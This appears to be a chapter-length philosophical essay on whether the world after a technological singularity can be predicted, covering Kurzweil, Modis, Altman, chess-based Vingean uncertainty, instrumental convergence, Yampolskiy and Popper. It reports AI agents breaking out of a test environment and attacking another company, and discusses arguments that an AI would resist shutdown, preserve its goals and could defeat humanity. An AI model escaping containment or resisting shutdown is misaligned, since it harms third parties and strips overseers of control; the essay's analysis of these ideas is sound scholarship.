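It is good evidence against the exponential in Modis's table, but Kurzweil didn't forecast that exponential. Modis's curve is exponential in the number of the milestone, not in years. Each gap between milestones is a bit less than half the one before, so all the remaining milestones, however many there are, have to fall before about 2022. Kurzweil had already rejected this kind of extrapolation in 2006, when the blogger Kevin Drum extended one of Kurzweil's milestone charts to the present. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis is logarithmic, and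 said that such charts show only that change has accelerated. His objection applies to Modis's extrapolation, though he wasn't responding to Modis. It also means that the milestones, and the hyperbola that other researchers fitted to them, don't support Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, although he titled his own chart "Countdown to Singularity".

The case for the S-curve is also weak. The curves differ mainly at the last value, which reflects the 45 years between a cluster of milestones around 1950 (the transistor, nuclear energy, the structure of DNA) and another around 1995 (the internet, the human genome). The gap before that was 50 years, so the gaps had nearly stopped shrinking. But Kurzweil's list counts the personal computer as a separate event, only fourteen years before the World Wide Web. Adding it to Modis's list would remove most of the slowdown.

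It is also unclear who should decide whether a 29th milestone has happened. Modis suggests that advances in AI, robotics and other fields might together count as the milestone for 2033, but someone else could date an AI milestone to 2022 and say that the S-curve's prediction was eleven years too late.

Modis also argues on theoretical grounds that the world's complexity will fall, as it does after cream is stirred into coffee. The pattern in the coffee is simple at first, complicated in the middle and simple again at the end. But the coffee is a closed system, and he admits that the world his milestones describe is an open one.

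Modis also considers what the next two milestones, in 2033 and 2078, might be. The biochemist Paul Boyer, who contributed one of the thirteen lists, had predicted, without giving dates, that humans would devastate the environment and then disappear. Modis notes that some scientists might find this plausible for 2033 and 2078. He then offers a version he finds more realistic, with AI and a mission to Mars in 2033 and teleportation or the creation of life in 2078. The S-curve is equally compatible with both versions because, like the hyperbola for population, it gives dates but not the events that will happen on them.

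### Announcing that it has begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has taken the smooth view further than Kurzweil. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He added that the singularity happens "bit by bit", along "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly had made the same observation as an objection. If the curve looks like that from every point, its shape can't show that the singularity began in 2025 rather than in 1925.

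The image of the horizon doesn't settle whether prediction fails at the singularity. A person falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, which fits Altman's remark that the approach of superintelligence has so far been "much less weird" than it should be, but they could not go back. Altman may mean that AI development has become irreversible, which is a different claim from its being unpredictable.

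Altman treats the singularity as something he can forecast. He expected systems that produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that do useful work in the real world in 2027. In the 2030s, intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant". Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but people would find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. *Thanks For the Memos*, a critical reply to Altman's essay, objects that the default is "for everything to be not fine". Altman and the critic disagree about what is coming, but neither claims that it is unknowable.

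On 25 July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, agents running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about the attack and other advances.

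People judged the claim by different tests. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean that AI can now improve itself. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) said no, because AI can't yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The Hugging Face agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

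These tests can give different results for the same system. An AI that did most of the work of designing its successor but still pursued goals that people chose would pass Zahn's test and fail Jackson's. Altman's essay called the use of AI in AI research only "a larval version" of self-improvement, and he set no threshold for full self-improvement. Kurzweil had made a similar announcement in 2005, when he wrote that "we are now in the early stages of this transition".

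If forecasting continues inside the singularity, the word can still refer to something real, such as very rapid progress or machines that design better machines. People can measure both, and may find that both have started. But the word then no longer means that earlier models have stopped applying, and Altman plainly thinks that many of them still apply. He appeals to the industrial revolution, using two centuries of economic history to predict how people will cope with superintelligence.

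Altman recognises a limit on what he can foresee. He writes that it is "hard to even imagine" what people will have discovered by 2035, and his suggestions include solving high-energy physics and colonising space. He is much more confident about human habits, saying that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

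## Chess and the difference between predicting moves and predicting results

Kurzweil and Altman both describe a world with minds far smarter than ours, but neither answers the event horizon school's argument that only a mind at least as smart could predict such a mind. People usually illustrate this argument with chess, and the usual reply also comes from chess, where it is much easier to predict that a stronger player will win than to predict which moves they will make.

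### Why nobody can always predict a stronger player

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If a club player could always predict which move Deep Blue would make in a given position, she could make those moves in her own games and play as well as Deep Blue. Since she doesn't play that well, she can't always predict its moves. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence.

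Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a reference site about making advanced AI safe, adds that programmers who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". The qualification is needed because anyone with a copy of the program can run it and see what it does. People forecasting from before the singularity can't do this with a superintelligence, because nobody has built one yet.

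The argument works well for chess because someone who knows the right move can play it. But a spectator can predict that a weightlifter will lift 200 kilograms without being able to do so herself. So the argument covers only actions the forecaster could copy if she knew what they were, such as moves, plans and strategies.

The chess argument also shows only that the weaker player can't predict every move. Even a beginner can see that a grandmaster whose queen has just been captured will capture a queen in return. A good club player might guess most of Deep Blue's moves and still lose because of the few she missed.

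### Unsure of the moves, confident of the result

Yudkowsky answered the argument in several blog posts in 2008. In one of them, *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any given position he would guess the same next move for either. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change his forecasts of single moves, only his forecast of the final position, which he expects to be a win for Kasparov.

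His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He has no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident enough of reaching the airport that he gets into the car.

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

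where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. For a gap of 400 points this is 10/11, or about 0.91. The stronger player might, for example, win 86 games out of a hundred, draw ten and lose four.

Suppose a forecaster can narrow each of the stronger player's moves down to five, all equally likely. Over a game of forty moves she will guess about eight correctly, and her chance of getting all forty is about one in 10²⁸. But she can still say who will probably win. If the rating gap grows to 800 points, the stronger player's expected score rises to 0.99, though their moves become no easier for her to guess.

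When the gap is small, the result is hard to predict too. Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3.5 games to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a talk on the history of computer chess. Under the formula, that is the expected score for a gap of only about 58 points. Kasparov had beaten the machine the year before, and afterwards, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he guessed that he had "a few years left".

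Assigning a probability to every possible move doesn't fix the probability of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to choose each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

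The difference can be large. Suppose that one of the forecaster's five candidate moves is always a losing blunder, but she can't tell which. Deep Blue detects the blunder and avoids it. RandomBlue has a 4/5 chance of avoiding it each time, so it gets through forty moves without a blunder only about once in 7,500 games. The difference exists because the forecaster can't calculate every continuation to the end of the game. If she could, she would know which moves were blunders and the difference would disappear.

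If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake. The site calls the Deep Blue case Vingean uncertainty, in which we become less sure of a mind's exact actions but surer of their outcome as we come to think it more intelligent.

But you have to know which kind of opponent you face. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is just as surprising, and that each of those surprises makes you more confident of winning. If a new machine does something baffling, nobody can tell from its behaviour alone whether it is brilliant or broken. People know that Kasparov is brilliant because of the games he has won, and no superintelligence has such a record.

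### What has to be known in advance

Yudkowsky admits that to predict that he and his friend will reach the airport, he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. Forecasters need comparable knowledge to predict results after a singularity, and the chess example makes that knowledge look easier to get than it is.

In chess everyone knows what the players are trying to do. Even so, as Yudkowsky says in *Aiming at the Target* (2008), if he doesn't know which side Kasparov is playing, he can't predict whether White or Black will win. With a 400-point gap and an even chance of either colour, White's expected score is

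1/2 × 0.91 + 1/2 × 0.09 = 0.5.

He would make the same forecast if he had never heard of either player. He still knows that the better player will probably win, but he can't use that to predict which king will be in checkmate. A forecaster who knows that a superintelligence is coming, but not what it will want, is in the same position. She can predict that it will probably get what it wants, but not whether there will still be hospitals.

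Kasparov's win in 1996 shows how much it helps to know a machine's objectives. He wrote that he had worked out the computer's priorities and avoided giving it anything concrete to calculate toward, so it played without a plan. He could do this without predicting its moves, but the advantage lasted only until the next match.

Forecasters also need a measure of success. The rules of chess provide one by classifying every final position as a win, loss or draw. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a general measure of how powerfully a mind steers events. It is based on the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the mind's own standards, as the one it achieved. If that fraction is about one in a million, the mind has exerted 20 bits of power, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

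Someone must rank the outcomes before the calculation can start. Hanson objected in the comments that, without some limit on what preferences a mind might have, we could explain any behaviour as the pursuit of something. Yudkowsky answered that we should attribute preferences to a system only when they help us predict what it will do next. This is a good rule for studying a machine that already exists, but before the singularity we have no behaviour from which to infer a superintelligence's preferences.

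In a more radical objection, a commenter called Roko argued that a car designer can describe a good car before building it, but people today lack the concepts to describe what matters about the world after a singularity. Yudkowsky replied that people now dig miles underground for heat to light their homes, which no ancient candle-maker could have imagined, but they want the same result the candle-maker did.

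The example supports both of them. A candle-maker who predicted that people would have well-lit rooms would have been right, because people kept wanting light and he knew what a lit room was. But his forecast would not have covered night shifts or television. If the goal involves a concept that later minds revise, such as a good life, it is unclear how he could check his forecast. Yudkowsky set this last problem aside in his reply.

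Finally, the environment has to be stable enough for the mind to correct its mistakes. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compared the drive to the airport to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict because the thermostat keeps correcting it. If someone leaves all the windows open in January, the heating may not keep up.

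Some systems leave little time for corrections. Small errors grow in a pinball machine, as they do in Hamacher's chaotic market. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that even measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom wouldn't let you predict its path after twelve bounces. A good player can still use the flippers to keep the ball in play for a long time. A superintelligence might likewise get the results it wants in a chaotic world, but only where it can intervene often enough.

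The forecast could also fail if there were other superintelligences. A superintelligence would be much stronger than people, but its expected score against a rival of equal strength would be 0.5, so even a forecaster who knew both sides' goals could only guess the result.

### Forecasting without knowing the goal

Someone who doesn't know which side Kasparov is playing can still predict that he will try to protect his queen. White and Black want opposite results, but a queen helps either side win. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things are similarly useful for nearly every goal. If that is true, a forecaster can predict some of a superintelligence's behavior without knowing what it wants.

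The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008, starting from the economic model of a rational agent, which chooses whatever best serves its goals. He thought that an AI able to improve itself would come to resemble this model, because inconsistent choices waste resources. Such an AI would have "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless the designers counteract them. It would try to improve itself, keep its goals from changing, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. For example, he warned that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win if it is off.

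Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012. He first claimed that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so intelligence doesn't imply benevolence. Though this seems to make a superintelligence very hard to predict, he suggested three ways to do it. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copy a human brain, it may have human motives. Even if neither applies, some intermediate aims would serve a wide range of final goals in many situations. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, for example, will calculate more of them if it has more computers, and none after someone switches it off or gives it another goal.

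A forecaster can have good reason to expect an agent to keep its options open without knowing which option it will take. Suppose an agent wants one of five outcomes, A to E, each equally likely, and must choose between two doors. The left door leads only to A, while the right door leads to a room from which the agent can still reach B, C, D or E. A forecaster who knows nothing else can predict with 80 per cent confidence that the agent will take the right door. Once it is in the room, she has only a one-in-four chance of predicting which outcome it will choose.

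The 80 per cent also depends on all five goals being equally likely. If the designers built the agent to want A, the forecast is wrong.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined this in 2024 by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and choose actions that give it more choices later. But he found no such tendency toward the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

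Defenders can reply that resources often give an agent more choices later, and that nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. Both replies are fair, but neither restores the original confidence. Getting resources takes effort and can be risky, so an agent may have good reason not to pursue them even if they would help with nearly every goal. Money would help almost anyone's plans, yet few people rob banks. The effort and risk might be trivial for a superintelligence, but then the forecast depends on its power relative to others as well as on its rationality. And if people choose the goals, a forecaster needs to know what they will choose, because a machine told to maximise a company's profits has more use for extra resources than one told to paint a bench by noon and stop.

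In 2025, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler disputed a different item on the list, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. On their account, an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it still has. This conflicts with Gallow's finding of a tendency to preserve desires.

The natural reply is that the agent decides before the change. A novelist who wants her book to exist, and knows that a pill would destroy her wish to write it, already has a reason not to take the pill. This seems right for goals about how the world should be. It is less convincing for a goal such as doing whatever one wants at the time, because that goal survives any change in one's wants. So the forecast that a superintelligence would protect its goals depends partly on what kind of goals they are, which the forecaster hoped not to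 need to know.

Deep Blue is a useful test of Omohundro's example. More processors would have helped it win, and being switched off would have stopped it from winning, but it did nothing to get more processors or prevent a shutdown. Its programmers had built it to search chess positions, which didn't include its hardware or power supply. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes a related point about a novice who plays a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. Instrumental convergence therefore applies only to a system that can both reason about the wider world and act in it. Omohundro and Bostrom had such systems in mind, and a superintelligence would presumably be one.

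Yudkowsky also used the idea to interpret alien technology. If explorers found a machine with superconducting cables, they could tell that it carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. But the explorers, unlike a forecaster, could inspect the machine, and they would recognise the cables because people already know what superconductors do. A forecaster can list only the useful things people have already thought of.

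Bostrom himself warned that a superintelligence might pursue even the predictable aims in ways that would never occur to us. We may be able to forecast that it will acquire energy, but forecasting that it will do so by building solar panels is much riskier.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn the chess argument into an impossibility proof. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof is as follows.

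1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

If step 1 means that the person can predict *every* decision without help, the proof is reasonably convincing. But someone who can't predict every decision may still be able to predict most of them. A person can surely predict a superintelligence's answer to 2 + 2 if it has reason to answer correctly, and this doesn't make the person a superintelligence. The proof doesn't show how many decisions a person would miss, or which ones.

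Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says statistical predictions can still be better than random, and cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find out what each cell will do is to run the whole process, yet a simpler grid can reproduce their large-scale behaviour.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the mind being predicted. Chess doesn't fit this rule well. A reader of *Aiming at the Target* remarked that Kasparov would have more trouble predicting an amateur's moves than the amateur would have predicting Kasparov's. Kasparov will usually play one of the few good moves available, but an amateur can blunder in many ways.

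Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This may be true, since hardly anything is completely safe, but it doesn't follow from the proof. Nobody can always predict Deep Blue's next move, yet its programmers could make sure it was legal. Whether anyone could place comparable limits on a superintelligence is a separate question. He mentions Rice's theorem, by which no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. But the theorem still allows engineers to prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind.

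After the proof, Yampolskiy claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, and that these reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. This goes well beyond what Omohundro and Bostrom argued. A machine whose only goal was to switch itself off would not need greater intelligence if it could already reach the switch.

### Which forecasts survive

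The distinction between predicting moves and predicting results lets us sort content claims about the world after a singularity by what a forecaster would need to know to make each one.

| Forecast | What the forecaster needs to know |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence will beat people at chess | That it is far more capable and is trying to win |
| It will achieve a particular goal | That it has this goal, that the goal is possible, and that no equal opposes it |
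| It will try to gain resources | That its goal needs more than it has, and that getting more costs it little |
| It will look after people | That it wants to, and what it counts as looking after them |
| People will spend their days in a particular way | All of the above, and what people will want and be allowed to do |

The chess argument doesn't undermine the claims near the top of the table, because they are about results and don't depend on how the machine achieves them. Bostrom's 1998 forecast of space colonisation is in the third row, Kurzweil's forecast of "devoted servants" is in the fourth, and Altman's forecast about swimmers is in the fifth. The last two could still come true, but a forecaster can't support them by pointing to how intelligent the machines will be.

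Forecasts of extinction can still be made conditionally. If a superintelligence had goals to which people were irrelevant, wanted the resources they depend on, and could take them easily, people would probably die. Critics often ask how exactly it would happen, and the usual answer is that a beginner can't say how Kasparov will beat her either. That is a fair answer about exact moves. But the beginner knows that Kasparov can win from the starting position, because he has done it many times. At noughts and crosses, he could never beat a child who had learned the right replies. Arbital accepts that superhuman play is impossible in games so simple and closed that people already know the best strategy.

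Someone who predicts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity therefore doesn't have to name the method, but needs some reason to think that the world is more like chess than like noughts and crosses. One reason, which Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital, is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain. A tenth-century general could not have described a machine gun, but he could have made a good guess about who would win if someone had told him that his army would face soldiers with a thousand more years of inventions.

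## Popper's argument about future knowledge, and the proposal to drop the concept

A tenth-century general could not have described a machine gun because nobody had yet thought of one. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this kind of ignorance makes the course of history unpredictable. His argument doesn't depend on minds smarter than ours, and it applies to the tenth century as much as to the twenty-first. If it is sound, the world after a singularity may be unpredictable only in the way every future is.

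### Popper's argument and the invention of the wheel

Popper gave the argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to have found laws of historical development. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
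3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper found step 2 convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The best-known illustration comes from *After Virtue* (1981) by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who credited the idea to Popper. In the Stone Age, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. The first answers by describing the rim, the hub and the axle, and in doing so invents the wheel, so nobody can invent it later.

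According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, this was one of four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre found in human affairs. None of them involves superhuman minds. The other three are that people can't predict some of their own future decisions, that they try to outguess one another as players in a game do, and that chance affects what happens.

The wheel is a slightly misleading example because it is so simple that describing it amounts to inventing it. People can often say what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones. I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, without getting much closer to building one. So the example shows that people can't predict in detail what a superintelligence will invent, but it doesn't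 rule out predicting that one will arrive.

Popper admitted that his brief case for step 2 was not a logical proof, but said he had one, which he published in 1982. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If a machine worked out on Monday the theory it was going to discover on Friday, it would have discovered the theory on Monday. Popper applied the argument to whole societies as well as to single scientists.

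Popper's limit would apply even to a superintelligence, which could not know its own discoveries in advance. It differs from the limit in the chess argument, where a weaker mind can't always predict a stronger one. Vinge reported in 2010 that some people hope to follow the singularity by becoming smarter themselves. They might understand each discovery when it came, but they still couldn't foresee it.

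The move from step 2 to step 3 is less secure. Rain strongly influences a harvest, and nobody can predict in March which days in June will be wet, but farmers can predict that they will harvest wheat in late summer. Popper acknowledged that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the predicted events, and that economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

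That exception is useful to people who forecast a singularity. An article on Mises Wire, a free-market economics site, mentions the defence that Marx described tendencies, not inevitable events. Chalmers's argument is similar, since he says only that superintelligence will come if nothing prevents people or machines from building what they can. Popper's argument is much weaker against such a claim than against a forecast that gives an unconditional date.

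Step 1 is also a generalisation from history, and Popper needs it to remain true. If knowledge stopped growing, or stopped mattering much, the future might become quite easy to predict. So his conclusion about unpredictability rests on the assumption that one past pattern will last.

Elsewhere in the book, Popper warned against treating a trend as a law. His example was population growth, a trend he said could persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Three years later von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published their population curve, and the trend it described later changed in roughly that way.

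### Whether a singularity marks a special horizon

If Popper is right that nobody can foresee discoveries, then every generation has faced the limit on prediction that Vinge places at the singularity. A physicist in 1890, for example, could not have predicted quantum mechanics or the electronics that depends on it. If the strong form of the unpredictability claim rests on discoveries being unforeseeable, it applies to next year too, and gives no reason to draw a line at the singularity.

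One reply is that a singularity would pack many unforeseeable discoveries into a short time. Suppose a forecaster's picture of the world stays useful until five major discoveries have been made. She can forecast about fifty years ahead if such discoveries come once a decade, but only six months ahead if machines make ten a year. Corrections would also come too late, because a government that needs two years to revise its plans would be twenty discoveries behind by the time it finished.

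A case in Chalmers's paper shows how strong the compression could be. It combines the halving rule for chip design with growth in intelligence, so that every two years of machine thinking produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, and just under four calendar years have passed. If physical limits stopped the process there, the machines would do about a thousand years of thinking in the fifth year. They might not make a thousand years' worth of discoveries, because experiments take time, as Max More pointed out in 1998. But most forecasts would fail even if the machines made only fifty years' worth of discoveries in that year.

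The reply is a good one, and it gives the singularity a horizon that other periods lack. But it supports only the weak form of the unpredictability claim, because it implies the usual kind of ignorance about the future, only sooner. This fits Hanson's view that foresight fades gradually. The reply also relies on the claim that discoveries will come faster after the singularity, which is itself a claim about what that period will be like.

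Another reply is that people can forecast the timing or number of discoveries without knowing what they will be. A patent office does this when it hires examiners for next year's applications without knowing what those applications will describe. Moore's law similarly predicted the number of transistors on a chip for decades without specifying how engineers would fit them on. Even sceptics use such forecasts. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, bases part of his separate case against rapid growth in machine intelligence on the claim that good ideas become harder to find.

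So Popper's argument does not rule out the date claim, but totals are a poor guide to the individual discoveries that change history. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Within weeks Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the number of physics papers published that year could not have helped anyone predict Szilard's idea.

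Forecasts of superintelligence may depend on single discoveries too. In 2010 Chalmers thought people still had to find the right algorithms and that no one had come close. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. He was forecasting when people would discover something, without claiming to know what it was. Such a forecast is coherent, and we should expect its range of dates to be wide.

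### Literal, metaphorical or nonsensical

Popper's argument makes the singularity less special, but Melvin Chen, a philosopher in Singapore, wants to drop the concept altogether. In *A Trilemma for the Singularitarian* (2023), published in *Philosophy & Technology*, he argues against the claims that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act deliberately to make it beneficial or at least harmless. He says the concept has to be literal, metaphorical or nonsensical, and that it fails in all three cases.

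Taken literally, he says, a singularity is an artefact of mathematics. One of his examples is water circling a drain. Its speed is roughly

s = c / r,

where r is the distance from the centre and c is a constant that depends on how fast the water was turning to begin with. At r = 0 the formula has no value, and just outside the centre it gives speeds greater than that of light. No bath has ever contained such water. The formula leaves out something that matters near the centre, and Chen expects the same of any formula that sends technology to infinity.

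Most people who forecast a singularity avoid this problem by using the word as a metaphor for a vast change that technology will cause. As Chen reads them, they mainly argue that technological progress has long been accelerating and will probably keep accelerating for at least several more decades, which would radically change our bodies, minds and societies. He objects that an S-curve, of the kind Modis favours, fits the same data as well as an exponential. The data therefore don't settle whether the change will come.

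This is a fair objection to anyone who relies on the curves alone. But an S-curve can level off after a radical change as easily as before one. Suppose computing power doubles every two years and has so far reached 1 per cent of its ceiling. It would grow fiftyfold in about thirteen years on a logistic curve and about eleven on an exponential. If that much computing were enough for superintelligence, the logistic curve would delay it by only about two years. To rule out the change, Chen would have to show that the ceiling is low, which the general shape of an S-curve doesn't do.

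He also claims more than his objection can support. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, we should be unsure which is true, but he concludes that the metaphorical claim is "probably downright false". He bases this on what he calls a natural law of logistic growth, which he takes from how species run short of food and space. Technology can't grow forever, because it needs energy and materials, but the forecasts only require it to keep growing for a few more decades.

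His other support is the "slowdown hypothesis", which Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed in 2012. They imagine a list of all the processes that make up general intelligence and score a machine on each, from 0 for no ability to 1 for full ability. Each missing process that researchers discover needs its own research, as do its interactions with the others, so the remaining distance to general intelligence may shrink more slowly than it seems to. This may be right, but Chen stresses that nobody knows the complete list. Without it, nobody can calculate the distance or tell whether progress is slowing down.

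The remaining possibility is that talk of a singularity is nonsense. Chen says that a claim containing a nonsensical concept can't be shown to be false, and is therefore pseudoscience by Popper's test. But Popper used falsifiability to separate science from other statements, many of which he thought were meaningful. And some claims about singularities are easy to test. The hyperbolic forecast of population growth has failed, and Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030.

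Chalmers's second paper on the subject, which answers 26 commentaries on his first, gives another reason to doubt that the whole discussion is nonsense. He counts about four authors who think a singularity likely, about eleven who lean that way or discuss the idea sympathetically, and about seven complete sceptics. Several of them attack particular premises. For example, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new level as better than the last by at least some fixed amount, so they were disagreeing about whether machines can keep making steps of that size, a question both men understood.

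### If nobody can foresee innovation

Chen's best argument is a brief reply to an imagined objection that the S-curve is premature, because engineers may find something better than silicon and nobody can tell in advance what is possible. He answers that if nobody can tell, the objector also has no principled grounds for saying that a singularity is near.

Suppose Ben predicts superintelligence by 2045 because computing keeps getting cheaper. A critic points out that silicon chips are approaching physical limits, and Ben answers that nobody can foresee what engineers will invent. His answer prevents the critic from ruling out 2045, but Ben's prediction also depends on what engineers will invent. He can therefore claim only that superintelligence by 2045 is possible, not that it is likely.

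Ben can avoid Popper's objection by making a weaker claim. He may be unable to say which technology will replace silicon and still expect that one will. Kurzweil lists five computing technologies, which makes four successful transitions. The rule of succession, an old formula for making estimates from a short record, puts the chance of a fifth success at (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 5/6. That is probably too high, because Kurzweil picked a field in which growth had continued. Someone in 1970 who had seen jets replace propellers and knew that the supersonic Concorde was in flight tests might have expected still faster airliners, but today's airliners are slower than Concorde.

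Even so, Ben would have some evidence for his date without needing to know the content of any discovery. Chen's argument therefore works against people who say that nothing about innovation can be foreseen, not even its pace, but not against people who say only that its details can't be foreseen.

Popper's argument also works against sceptics. If nobody can foresee the pace of innovation, nobody can say that growth will level off before machines surpass people. Chen tries to avoid this by arguing that S-curves govern the growth of complexity throughout the universe and that there is no reason to exempt technology. But then he is claiming to know something about the pace of future innovation, so he can't also hold that innovation is unforeseeable. Someone who does hold that view should refuse to say whether a singularity is near or far.

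The argument also limits which claims a writer can combine. A writer can predict when the singularity will happen and also say that nothing after it can be predicted, if the cause of the unpredictability first appears at that date, as superhuman minds do in Vinge's account. A writer who thinks the future is unpredictable because innovation is wholly unforeseeable cannot also give a date, since building the first superhuman mind requires innovation.

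### Coming close to infinity

Chalmers avoids most of this because he neither requires an infinity nor relies on a trend. He uses "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, and keeps a separate, "very strict" sense for speed and intelligence becoming infinite. The process he has in mind would stop at some physical limit far beyond human levels, but he says it would be similar enough to a mathematician's singularity that the name is "not altogether inappropriate".

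Chen calls this a "quasi-literal" account and replies that Chalmers must choose between a literal singularity, which he would have to admit will never happen, and a metaphorical one, which faces the objection about S-curves.

The drain example shows what is wrong with this reply. If the water moves at 10 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres from the centre, then by the formula it moves at 50 centimetres a second when it is 2 centimetres away. An insect caught in the current could drown there even though the water never reaches infinite speed. A formula can be accurate close to its singularity without being accurate at the singularity, and Chalmers's argument requires only that it be accurate close by.

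Chalmers can also accept that the word is a metaphor without defending an exponential curve. His argument rests on claims about what can build what, for example that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, which he takes to be a machine. Chen says it is hard to imagine a defense of the metaphorical sense that doesn't appeal to acceleration but would be as influential as one that does. Chalmers's argument is at least a defense of that kind, and how influential it is has no bearing on whether it is sound.

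None of this shows that an intelligence explosion will happen. Getting close to a limit still takes many large improvements, and each may be harder than the last. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an answer to recent philosophical critics, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improving AI systems could credibly change in ways that matter for safety within a short time. This conclusion doesn't rely on infinity, and people can dispute it without agreeing on what "singularity" means.

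### What dropping the word would change

Chen recommends that researchers stop using the concept and work on real problems instead. Ugar (2025), in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, similarly complains that the discussion is hype that distracts ethicists from present harms such as algorithmic bias. Whether researchers' time is better spent elsewhere depends partly on how likely a singularity is. Chalmers thinks that even a 1 per cent chance of one within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, while thousands or millions worked on other things.

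We can test the effect of dropping the word by rewriting the three claims from the original objection without it: "Machines will be better than people at designing machines by 2045. Nobody can know anything about the world after that. Progress will then be faster still." The last two claims conflict as they did before, so changing the vocabulary does not resolve the contradiction.

Rewriting a claim without the word "singularity" does help with a different fault, a shift in the word's meaning. "The trends show that the singularity is near, so we can't predict the world of 2050" sounds like an argument because "singularity" can mean fast growth at the start of the sentence and a limit on foresight at the end. Without the word, it becomes "Computing is getting cheaper, so we can't predict the world of 2050", and a reader will ask for the missing steps.

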